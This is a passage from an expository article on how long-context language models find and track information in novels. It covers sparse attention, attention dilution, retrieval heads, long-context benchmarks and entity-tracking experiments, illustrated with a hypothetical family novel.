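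The riskiest way to save memory is to permanently delete parts of the cache. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies fixed-size caches, in which new tokens overwrite old ones once the cache is full. One leading rule, H2O, overwrites the tokens that have received the least attention so far. In the Cole novel, few tokens between chapters 3 and 40 are likely to attend to the fire, so the rule might well delete it just before it becomes important. Seeger and colleagues show that models do better when trained with the deletion rule in place. H2O is not widely used. Methods that select from a complete cache avoid this deletion problem because they can still find the letter in chapter 40, though they can fail to select it.

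*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, May 2026) tests what happens when a model misses a token that it needs. The researchers asked five small models, with one to eight billion parameters, to add short lists of numbers between 1 and 3. The sum depends on every number, so they knew exactly which tokens the models needed. In tests with eight numbers, hiding one number from the model changed the answer much more often than hiding one filler word such as "the".

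They then varied the length of the list from 2 to 16 numbers and let the model see only a fixed quantity of them, between two and six, along with the rest of the prompt. Once the list grew beyond that quantity, the model's predictions moved sharply away from those it made with the full list. No such jump occurred when the model could see all the numbers.

The experiment is deliberately harsh. The sum of a list depends on every number in it, and the fixed selection kept numbers at random, whereas DeepSeek's method keeps the tokens with the highest scores. The result therefore shows how much error a missed token can cause, but not how often a trained selector misses one.

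A second measurement by Dehghankar and Asudeh suggests when a fixed quantity of tokens is most likely to be too small. They recorded the attention of a 14-billion-parameter model as it reasoned through a scheduling problem, and measured the smallest share of the earlier text that accounted for half of the attention weight. This was about 2% at some routine steps, such as finishing a sentence, and about 6% at some steps where the model checked its current plan against conditions from much earlier in the text. The text was under 3,000 tokens long, so the percentages do not carry over to a novel, but the variation may. Their method, Louver, instead retrieves every token whose score exceeds a threshold. On three RULER tasks at 32K tokens, using about 10% of the cache, Louver averaged 90.7%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary attention and 82.7% for H2O with the same budget as Louver.

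The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model with a mixture of full attention and a kind that needs less computation because it compresses earlier text into a running summary. M2 returned to full attention in every layer. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the mixed versions had matched full attention on standard tests but did worse on reasoning that combines several pieces of evidence. M3 has sparse attention, which keeps a complete cache of the earlier text but draws on only selected parts of it.

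None of these experiments used a novel, so applying their results to fiction is an inference. Finding out who put the letter in the fire may take perhaps a hundred tokens, which fit easily in a selection of 2,048. Tracing how Harriet's guilt affects her behaviour over fifty chapters may require a hundred tokens from each chapter, or about 5,000 in all. A single selection of 2,048 tokens could not include them all, just as the fixed selection could not include all the numbers.

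A model has some ways to make up for this. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes a separate selection in each of its 61 layers for each token it writes, so a 300-token answer involves more than 18,000 selections, and different ones can pick up different chapters. The model's numbers for a late mention of Harriet may also already reflect what she did earlier. Both depend on the relevant passage scoring high at some point, so the model is most likely to miss passages that matter to the question but do not resemble it, as with the fire and the quarrel.

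The one direct comparison on novels showed no such loss. Wang and colleagues gave versions of Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions about full-length novels of 70,000 to 746,000 tokens. With the same method of renumbering positions and the same training data, ordinary attention scored 62.4 and DeepSeek's selection method 62.0. Recursive Sparse Attention scored 66.8. For a model of this size, selecting a few percent of the text did not measurably harm its answers about novels. The comparison doesn't show how much of each novel the questions required, and a small model may get the hardest ones wrong with any kind of attention. In RULER's test of combining facts from two documents, at a million tokens, a model with Recursive Sparse Attention answered one question in 16 correctly, and one with ordinary attention answered none.

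## Finding a passage in a long text

The longer a book is, the more text competes with the hundred or so tokens about the burning letter for each head's attention.

### How length dilutes attention

Suppose one earlier token is relevant and has the score s, while n other tokens all score zero. Since exp(0) is 1, the softmax gives the relevant token the weight

w = exp(s) / (exp(s) + n).

The weight is one half when exp(s) = n, so the score has to reach ln n, the natural logarithm of n. That is 11.8 for a novel of 130,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million tokens. A score of 4, which gave "Edwin" 87% of the weight among three tokens in the earlier example, would give it 0.04% among 130,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule for scores that vary, with the relevant token needing a lead of about ln n over the average of the others.

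The score a relevant token needs to get half the weight rises slowly, by 0.7 each time the text doubles in length. But a head computes each score from two tokens and the distance between them, so its scores do not rise just because the text is longer. A head trained on texts of 8,192 tokens might learn to give a relevant token a score of 9.0, just enough for half the weight. With the same score, that token would get 5.9% of the weight in an average novel and 0.8% in a million tokens. The rest of the mixture would come from text unrelated to the query.

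When nothing in a text is strongly relevant, attention heads tend to put their weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, so some of the weight never reaches the content. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with ordinary fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample, and a sink took most of the rest. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that takes half the weight does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand, because many more tokens have to share the other half.

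Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured the dilution inside a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on collections of 256 short documents to name the one that answers a question, then tested it on collections of up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On questions from a web-search dataset, the model named the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000. In one of its later attention layers, the right document's share of the output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 19% with 2,500 and 1% with 10,000, while the output as a whole shrank by only about a third. With 10,000 documents, the layers above therefore still received a fairly strong signal, but almost none of it came from the right document.

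Individual heads often did better than the model as a whole. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of the questions, but the model answered only 18.8% correctly.

Dilution does not explain the entire fall. The researchers also trained a conventional search program from the same base model. It scores each document separately, so the documents do not compete for a fixed total of attention, but its accuracy still fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range. A larger collection contains more plausible wrong answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, close to the search program's result, so much of its fall may have the same cause.

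One remedy for dilution is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the relevant document leads a typical rival by Δ and the factor is c ln n, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + n^(1 − cΔ)),

which no longer shrinks with length as long as cΔ is greater than 1. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen among the designs that scale attention in this way. In the experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues, this change alone raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Adding a step in which the model picks 256 documents partway through and ignores the others brought it to about 20%, level with the search program.

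Sparse attention also reduces dilution, but it helps only if it selects the right text. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained several very small models on texts of 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. As the text grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the effective number of tokens over which full attention spread rose roughly 14-fold. It hardly rose in two sparse designs, HiLS and Native Sparse Attention, because both attend to a fixed number of text blocks. HiLS still found a hidden fact 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens, whereas Native Sparse Attention found it only 25% of the time at 32,000. As the text grew, Native Sparse Attention ranked the block containing the fact first much less often, so its attention was concentrated on the wrong text.

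### The heads that copy

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a model do, have traced much of this searching to a small minority of heads. Their work goes back to the 2022 description of induction heads, which copy a token that followed a similar pattern earlier in the text. If "Cole" followed "Harriet" earlier, such a head makes "Cole" more likely the next time "Harriet" appears.

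Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that similarly copy an answer from the text. They planted a sentence at ten depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and asked the model about it. A head got credit for a token of the planted sentence if it gave that token more weight than any other and the model then wrote the same token. In the models they examined, from four families, only 3% to 6% of heads got credit for more than a tenth of the sentence, and roughly half or more never got any.

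To test whether these retrieval heads cause the right answer, the researchers switched them off. With the top 50 disabled, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the planted-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Models missing only some of their retrieval heads tended to recover part of the sentence, while those missing more made something up. The planted sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and one model without its retrieval heads recommended the beach instead, in fluent English. In cases like this, the retrieval heads gave most of their weight to the first token of the text, the attention sink. In a partial failure on the Cole novel, a model might answer that Harriet burned a letter but leave out what her father wrote in it.

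A base model and versions of it with longer windows use the same heads for retrieval. The pattern of these heads barely changed between Llama-2-7B, which has a window of 4,000 tokens, and a later version with a window of 80,000. Long-context training seems to extend the reach of heads that already exist. Wu and colleagues also found that disabling these heads hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to keep going back to the question and to its own earlier steps.

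This method finds only heads that copy word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases. That matters for fiction. A model can answer "What did Harriet burn?" by copying "letter" from chapter 3, but a good answer to "Why does Harriet give up the house?" needs a word like "guilt", which may not appear in the scene where she burns the letter or the one where she gives up the house.

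### Needle tests

Greg Kamradt's needle test of 2023 made long-context search easy to measure. *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the tester takes a long series of essays, hides in it a sentence that gives eating a sandwich as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and asks the model what the best thing to do there is. The question repeats half of that sentence, and the essays are about other things, so little else in the text could be mistaken for the answer. Leading models soon scored close to 100%.

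In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models of the time a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. By that pattern, the burning of the letter, about 5% of the way into the book, should be easier for those models to find than Dorcas's remark to her neighbour in chapter 17.

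RULER (2024) extends the needle test to 13 tasks. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, Stanford CRFM, 2025) sorts them into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. In multi-key retrieval, the text contains several hidden facts of the same form, such as a different number for each of several words, and the model has to find one of them. In variable tracking, a kind of multi-hop tracing, the text sets one variable equal to a number, a second equal to the first and so on, and the model has to list every variable with that number. Aggregation includes finding the most common words in a text.

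These tasks become hard at very different lengths. Hu and colleagues trained a full-attention model on texts of 8,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, it scored 99% on a single needle, 92% on multi-key retrieval and 16% on variable tracking. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 75%, 4% and 5%. A good needle score is therefore a poor guide to performance on the other tasks. More encouragingly, Roberts and colleagues found that many of the 17 larger models they tested could follow several chains of clues through a text at once almost as well as one.

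HELM Long Context includes RULER's two question-answering tasks, which place the evidence among more than a thousand short documents. One task needs a single document and the other needs two. One of the two-document questions asks for the address of the pub where a soap-opera character is landlord, so a model has to find the pub's name on the character's page and then find the pub's page. Every model in the comparison scored higher on the two-document task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the best of them, scored 88% on it and 70% on the single-document task. A likely reason is that the single-document task takes its passages from a fairly small number of Wikipedia articles, so the passage that answers a question about Normandy is one of many about Normandy. If so, the similarity of the distractors mattered more than the number of steps.

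The newest results come from much longer texts. Subquadratic reports that SubQ Savant averaged 92.6% across all 13 RULER tasks at four million tokens. Mirendil reports that Fern, at ten million tokens, scored 100% on a single needle, 90% on a multi-key task and 45% on a multi-hop task. The best models of this kind can now find one clearly labeled fact in a text as long as 78 novels, but they still fail more than half the time when they have to follow a chain of facts.

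### Questions that do not repeat the text

A hidden sentence that repeats the words of the question is easy to find by matching words. NoLiMa, a test from 2025, removes most of the shared words. For example, the hidden sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that fact to find the sentence. At 32,000 tokens, most of the dozen leading models in the original test were less than half as accurate as they were on short texts.

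Chroma, which makes search software and so has some commercial interest in the answer, reached a similar view the same year. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even though near-perfect scores on the needle test had suggested that length no longer mattered.

OpenAI's MRCR makes search hard in a different way. The model gets a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the pieces, such as the sixth riddle about cars, and put a given random string of letters in front of it. The car riddles all answer the same request, so the model has to tell them apart by their order. The score is the similarity between the model's answer and the correct text, or zero if the random string is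 missing.

In 2025 this was very hard. The highest score in HELM Long Context was 25.6%, from Palmyra X5, made by the company Writer, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.4%. Newer models have almost solved it. The table shows scores reported by OpenAI and in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* on the version with eight identical requests. Both report the same figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their scores should be comparable.

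| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

A model that scores 100% is not missing passages in the middle of the text, at least on this task and up to half a million tokens. Both companies ran the new models with a lot of reasoning, which probably helps, because a model that first lists every request for a car riddle and then counts down the list has several chances to find the right one.

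For a novel, the closest equivalent to an MRCR question is something like "What does Edwin say in his third quarrel with Harriet?" MRCR is easier in one important way, because each request in the conversation has the same wording as the final question, while a novelist rarely labels a quarrel explicitly.

### Why a novel is a harder haystack

The sandwich stands out among the essays because nothing else in them is about San Francisco. In a novel, the relevant passage has the same author, style and characters as everything around it. The Coles write and receive letters throughout the book, servants light fires in every winter chapter, and Edwin's name is on hundreds of pages.

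Because of the softmax, such distractors do more harm than ordinary text. Suppose a token in the burning scene scores 20, far above the 11.8 it needs against 130,000 unrelated tokens. If 20 tokens elsewhere in the book score 19, because they also concern letters, fires or Edwin, the first token gets about 12% of the weight. To get half, it would have to score 3 points higher than all twenty, and better matching of words like "letter" would raise their scores too.

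The results of Gollapudi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their search program, given 10,000 documents in each case, found the right one for 79.5% of questions from an encyclopedia-based dataset and 20.2% of the web-search questions. Since the number of documents was the same, the gap has to come from the questions and from how easily one document can be mistaken for another. They also tested MSA-4B, a model trained on very long texts, which had been nearly perfect on RULER's needle task but scored only 16.0% on the web-search questions.

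Names can also make a passage hard to find. The text may call Harriet "Miss Cole", "his sister", "Mrs Lyle" or just "she", and the burning scene may not contain her first name. A model can then find the scene only if a lower layer has already linked "she" to Harriet, possibly from a name several paragraphs back.

A reader's question rarely uses the novelist's words. Someone might ask who destroyed the father's last message, when the text says that Harriet held the sheet to the candle until it caught. Many questions about a novel, such as why a character behaves differently in the second half, can't be answered from a single passage. For those, the model has to work out what to look for before it can search.

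### What models find in real novels

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, which average more than 200,000 tokens. Students of English literature and other keen readers wrote the questions about books they had already read, and attached the passages that supported each answer. In the main version of the test, a model writes a short answer and GPT-4 marks it. Human readers who knew the books scored 90% on a sample of five novels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, scored 62.3%, and GPT-4 scored 46.9%. These models date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern of their mistakes is still informative.

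The questions come in three kinds. Single-hop questions (about 43%) can be answered from one short stretch of text, while multi-hop questions (35%) require several paragraphs or chapters. Detail questions (22%) also require only a sentence or two, but are about something too minor to affect the rest of the plot, such as the number of candles Madame Magloire lights at Jean Valjean's last dinner with the Bishop in *Les Misérables*. The table gives two models' scores by kind of question and by whether the evidence comes before or after the 100,000th token.

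| NovelQA questions | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Detail | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| Multi-hop | 32.8% | 30.3% |
| Evidence before token 100,000 | 53.6% | 62.0% |
| Evidence after token 100,000 | 32.0% | 30.6% |

Most of the low score on details comes from one group of questions, the roughly 40% that concern the meaning of a sentence or symbol. This group includes a standard question in which the model gets a paraphrase of a sentence and has to name the chapter that contains the original. GPT-4 answered 13% of the questions in this group correctly. On the other detail questions, about characters, settings, relationships and plot, it averaged about 55%, not far below its single-hop score. So the models could often find a minor fact when the question named it, but they were much worse at finding a sentence from its meaning alone. NoLiMa isolates this difficulty,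 though here the model also had to know which chapter the sentence was in.

Questions about relationships were also difficult. GPT-4 got 41.7% of them right, compared with 65.9% for plot questions. Some relationship questions ask how a character is connected to an alias, such as Jean Valjean to Ultime Fauchelevent.

When a novel was too long for a model's window, the researchers cut text from the end. About 18% of all the supporting passages lay beyond token 130,000, so GPT-4, with its 128,000-token window, never received them. Its fall from 53.6% to 32.0% therefore partly reflects missing text. Claude 2.1 had a 200,000-token window, and only about 6% of the passages lay beyond token 210,000, which is at most about a third of those after token 100,000. Even if Claude had failed every question that depended on the passages beyond token 210,000, its score on late evidence should have stayed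 near 40%, but it was 30.6%. The rest of the loss came from Claude failing to use text in its window, or from late questions being harder in some other way.

*NovelQA* also complicates the "lost in the middle" pattern. In novels of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 and two smaller models were less accurate on the middle of the text. In longer novels, accuracy fell towards the end instead, which Wang, Ning and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training texts of that length. This is worse for a reader, because a novel's closing chapters usually explain the earlier ones.

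When the researchers asked the models to quote the passages that supported their answers, GPT-4 averaged 31.7 out of 100 for the quality of its evidence and Claude 2.1 averaged 25.0. Some scores were low because the models did not follow the instructions. The models also had to answer all the questions about a book, about 26 on average, in one reply, which probably made both answering and quoting harder. GPT-4 could answer 34.3% of the questions without the book, because most of the novels are famous.

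InfiniteBench, also called ∞Bench, is an earlier set of long-text tasks, some of them on novels. It replaces the names of the main characters to make it harder for a model to answer from memory. HELM Long Context uses two of its novel tasks, with 100 examples of each and no text longer than 128,000 words. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the plot, such as which species of dinosaur probably attacked a character called Ernie. GPT-4.1 got 97% right, and the other models, all from late 2024 or 2025, scored between 72% and 92%. In the second, the model summarises a novel and is scored on how much its wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. The best model scored only 0.176 out of 1, but a good summary in different words would also score low.

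The models that did well on the plot questions scored at most 25.6% on MRCR. Multiple choice is easier to score well on, since guessing gives 25% and the four options supply words to search for. The dinosaur question names Ernie and lists the candidate species, so a model only has to find the attack and compare. An open question, such as why Harriet gives up the house, gives the model much less to search with.

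## Keeping track of characters, places and time

A model can answer many questions about a novel from one good passage, but to track a character it needs several, because new facts replace old ones and it has to know which came last. For example, if the housemaid Dorcas in the Cole novel moves four times under two names, the model has to recognize that both names are hers and work out which move was the last to say where she ends up.

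| Chapter | What the text tells | Where Dorcas is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dorcas sees Harriet burn the letter. | The Coles' house |
| 17 | Dorcas marries Tom Pell in Thornby and stays there. | Thornby |
| 22 | The Pells move to Leeds, where Tom dies and his widow buries him. | Leeds |
| 29 | Mrs Pell goes back to the village of her wedding. | Thornby |
| 36 | Mrs Pell returns to the town where Tom lies buried. | Leeds |
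| 38 | Harriet remembers Dorcas standing at the grate. | Leeds |

Dorcas is in Leeds during the quarrel in chapter 40, but no single passage is enough to establish this. The chapters that call her Dorcas place her in the Coles' house or in Thornby. Chapter 38 is the last to name her, but it recounts an event from chapter 3, so it doesn't give her latest location. Her latest move is in chapter 36, which calls her Mrs Pell and identifies Leeds only as the town with Tom's grave. A model also needs chapter 17 to learn that Mrs Pell is Dorcas, and chapter 22 to learn that Tom's grave is in Leeds.

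### Easy and hard updates

One can treat each event in a story as a function that takes the old state and returns the new one. "Dorcas moves to Leeds" is the function f(x) = Leeds, where x is her previous location. In a chain of such functions, the last one determines the result, so a model needs only her latest move to locate her.

Other events depend on the state before them. Suppose Harriet and Edwin have the east and west bedrooms and keep swapping them. The function is now s(east) = west and s(west) = east. Edwin is in Harriet's original room after nine swaps and back in his own after ten. A model that misses one swap will put him in the wrong room, because only an even number of swaps cancels out.

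*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tracking problems in classes. It describes each problem as a monoid, a set of updates with a rule for combining any two into one. The lowest class contains facts that nothing ever overwrites, as in a simple needle test. In the next class, each update gives the new value directly, as when a character moves to Leeds. Higher up, the tracked things affect each other to a limited extent, and the top class has no such limit.

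When a character in fiction moves, the text usually names the destination, so most moves probably belong to the second-lowest class. Mrs Pell's moves in chapters 29 and 36 are harder because the text describes them by referring to earlier events, and a model that has kept only her current address cannot work out where she has gone.

### How a model ties a name to its facts

Researchers call the link between a name and the facts about its bearer binding. Suppose a passage places Harriet in the library, Edwin in the garden and Dorcas in the kitchen, and a question asks where Edwin is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways for a model to retrieve the answer:

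- The positional mechanism uses order. Edwin belongs to the second pair, so the model fetches the place from the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name. The model looks for the pair that contains "Edwin" and outputs the place in it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "garden" itself. An earlier step has to supply the pointer, and it fails if the word is not in the text.

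The position of a mention in the text is a weak guide to who is where in a long book. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit earlier evidence that positional binding is strongest at the beginning and end of a text. A novel also contains thousands of sentences that place a character somewhere, so a model relying on position would have a very long list to count through. A character's name is a better guide, as long as it stays the same.

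A model also has to keep track of which facts belong to which person in a scene. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that language models keep separate internal slots for the entity being discussed and the one before it. The slots are largely independent, so a model represents "this person is angry" quite differently from "the previous person is angry". The tested models could use the previous entity's slot in only some ways. Newer leading models can do a task that exposes this limit, which suggests that they have developed other ways of linking facts to entities.

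When a fact about an entity changes, the model has to update the binding. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced how Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models do this by altering parts of the computation and observing the effect. They found a small group of attention heads that passes the binding along and uses the updated version to answer questions about the entity. This information appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads in Gemma, and mostly in the keys in Llama.

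### A running record or a late assembly

A model could keep a running record of characters, places and time, updating it at every event as a careful reader might. It could also leave the mentions scattered through the book and piece together the answer only when a question arrives. Experiments have found models doing versions of both.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a fixed set of objects through a series of rearrangements and give the order after each one. This kind of update is hard because each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before. A model that applied them one at a time would need a layer for each, so a 36-layer model like Qwen3-4B would lose track after 36 rearrangements.

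The models used a shorter method. Each layer combined neighbouring stretches of the sequence, doubling the stretch that one entry covered, so eight rearrangements take three layers and 1,024 take ten. Each entry describes how its stretch changes the order, and the model can apply that change to any starting order. Some models first computed whether the total number of exchanges was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the combining method to choose among the rest. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance. The odd-or-even step proved hard to carry out reliably, and models that relied on it sometimes did much worse on long sequences.

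Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating, but their results show that a model's layers can support an exact record of many changes. However, these models were trained on the task itself, and training on ordinary text does little to encourage the same behavior.

Tang and colleagues tested three such models, with 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on a task that Kim and Schuster devised in 2023. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, lists operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes, small classifiers meant to predict a given fact from a model's internal numbers, and applied them at the last word before the answer.

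In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model represented the contents of the one box it needed and hardly anything about the other six. Earlier layers did not hold earlier states of that box, as they would if the model worked through its changes in order. Instead, the model gathered the relevant mentions in parallel once the question made clear which ones mattered.

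When an object is removed from a box, the model must leave the object's name out of its answer even though the name appears in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the models do this by marking the object in a way that lowers its chance of appearing in the answer, whichever box the question is about. This shortcut works in the original task because each object exists only once and removals always name the right box. The researchers therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut fails. The table gives the share of answers in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

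| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

When the researchers erased the mark inside the model, the object reappeared in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations. Erasing the mark worked less often for the peach, where the model also has to get the order of the operations right.

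Fiction has counterparts to all three. Edwin might search the desk for a letter that was never there. The Coles own many letters, and a model that marks "letter" as destroyed in chapter 3 could omit another letter that Harriet still keeps. Characters often leave and return, though the larger model handled returns almost perfectly. These are only parallels, since the experiment used texts of a few sentences.

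Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the box texts name every object, so a model can look the names up once the question is asked. Novels name their characters too, which makes late assembly the likelier way for a model to answer questions about them. In that case, the model need not hold a record of "Dorcas: Leeds" anywhere after chapter 36. It has to find the right mentions in chapters 17, 22 and 36 while it answers, so every difficulty of finding a passage applies to each mention.

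Writing out intermediate steps should help. In CodeLlama-13B, the part of the signal that ties a removal to a particular box weakened steadily as more operations followed. Tang and colleagues offer this as the reason step-by-step answers do better, since each step covers fewer operations. A reader who wants to know where Dorcas is can ask the model to list her moves by chapter before it answers.

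### Tracking in short stories

Results on the box task made entity tracking look like an advanced skill. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used up to twelve operations and separately counted the boxes that no operation had affected, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description. The best open models it tested had been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of computer code. Kim and Schuster had earlier found that models trained only on ordinary text failed at the task, even with 175 billion parameters.

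*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, ranging from one object in one location to four objects in four. Models with only 410 million parameters matched human readers. The question also changed, from listing everything in a container to saying where an object ended up, which may explain part of the gap in results. In a novel, "Where is Dorcas?" is likewise easier to answer than "Who is in the house?"

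The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. When they answered in their own words, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on those with three objects. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect at every level of complexity. They still answered well when the stories used made-up words or unlikely objects, which suggests that they followed the events rather than just guessing a plausible place.

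A model from 2024 can easily follow a few named objects through a page of text. A novel is harder because a hundred thousand tokens can separate one update from the next, names can change, and the text may only imply that someone or something has moved.

### Forty novels

In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton and colleagues test how well models keep track of a story over whole books. They sampled books with clear chapters and a single story from 6,219 public-domain English works of fiction until they had ten in each of four length bands: under 32,000 tokens, 32,000 to 64,000, 64,000 to 128,000, and over 128,000. The forty books have 27 chapters on average. The longest band includes George Gissing's *Born in Exile* and Ouida's *Under Two Flags*. The shortest includes children's stories and single instalments of longer works, such as volume 5 of Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *Godolphin*, so some of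 the "novels" are incomplete.

Each score measures how well a model's answer for the whole text agrees with a reference built from its own answers for the separate chapters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how this works for the three tasks.

| Task | How the chapter answers form the reference | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary of each chapter | Chapter summaries in order | Similarity in meaning |
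| Last location of every character | Latest location recorded for each character | Overlap between the lists and similarity in meaning |
| Time that passes in the story | Sum of the times for all chapters | Relative error |

Each question covers the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the chapters. The researchers gave the model only the title and author, the unaltered text, the text with each chapter in a separate message, only the chapters that the question covered, or the chapters in random order. They also combined the last three changes, which made nine versions of the input for every book.

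The seven models date from early 2025 or shortly before: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral Small 3.1. Qwen 3 can reason in writing before it answers, but the researchers switched this off to compare it fairly with the others.

Scores were similar for books under 64,000 tokens and generally fell beyond that length, most steeply for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Removing the chapters that a question did not cover improved the answers, especially for the longest books and for questions about the shortest stretches, so the extra text had lowered answer quality even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. Putting each chapter in its own message made little difference.

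Shuffling the chapters worsened summaries and answers about locations when the question covered only the first part of a book and the model had to pick those chapters out of the disordered text. In one example, GPT-4.1 received the five chapters of Anthony Trollope's *Christmas at Thompson Hall* in random order and still summarised them in the correct order, perhaps because the chapters were numbered.

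### Does understanding collapse after 64,000 tokens?

The version of the paper published in March 2026 adds a fifth author, Mia Ferrante, and a remark in the abstract that the cost of human annotation has kept other tests on novels small. It still reports results for seven models and concludes that none keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens.

The scores in the 2025 preprint support a narrower conclusion. GPT-4.1's summaries scored between 0.80 and 0.82 in all four length bands. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also reliable on summaries and elapsed time at every length. Every model did poorly on locations, even in short books. When the question covered the whole book, the average location score was below 0.2 in every band, so it had little room to fall at 64,000 tokens.

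Context windows account for some of the decline. Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 have windows of 128,000 tokens, too small for any book in the longest band. The same is true of DeepSeek V3, which Hamilton and colleagues list with a window of a million tokens but DeepSeek released with 128,000. Only GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout could read the ten longest books in full, and these three declined the least.

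The reference answers cause a more serious problem, because a chapter read alone is often a poor guide to the book. In *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, Mrs Brown mistakes a room in a Paris hotel for her own and puts a mustard plaster on the throat of a sleeping man. GPT-4.1 described him as a stranger when it summarised the second chapter alone, but named him as Mr Jones when it summarised the same chapter with access to the whole story. The second summary is better informed, but its difference from the first lowers its score.

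Dorcas would cause the same problem. Someone who reads only chapter 36 learns that a Mrs Pell has gone to the town where a man named Tom is buried, and chapter 38 alone seems to put Dorcas at the Coles' grate. The reference could therefore list Mrs Pell and Dorcas as two women and place neither in Leeds. A model that tracked her correctly through the book would then score worse than one that made the same mistake as the reference.

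The score for locations also depends on which characters a model lists. The usual measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either. The prompts ask for a brief answer, so a model may list only the main characters. If it names 12 for the whole book and 40 people appear across the separate chapters, the overlap cannot exceed 12/40, or 0.3, even if it places all 12 correctly. Some of the low scores may come from short lists rather than a failure to track locations.

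Adding up the time covered in each chapter leaves out the time that passes between chapters. If fifty chapters each cover one day and Edwin spends twelve years abroad between two of them, the reference value is fifty days. For whole books, the average time scores stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90 under every version of the input, and models given only the title and author did as well as those given the text. The score is therefore not evidence that a model tracked how much time passes in the story.

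An answer key from human readers would settle these points. The published results also cover only older models. Newer ones have larger context windows and reason before they answer, and could write down each character's moves first.

### Relationships that change

Harriet and Edwin begin as an estranged sister and brother, and by the end of the quarrel she has given up her share of the house to him. A change in a relationship is harder to record than a change of location, because a character can be in only one place at a time but can resent and love the same person. The turning point may also be as slight as a gesture.

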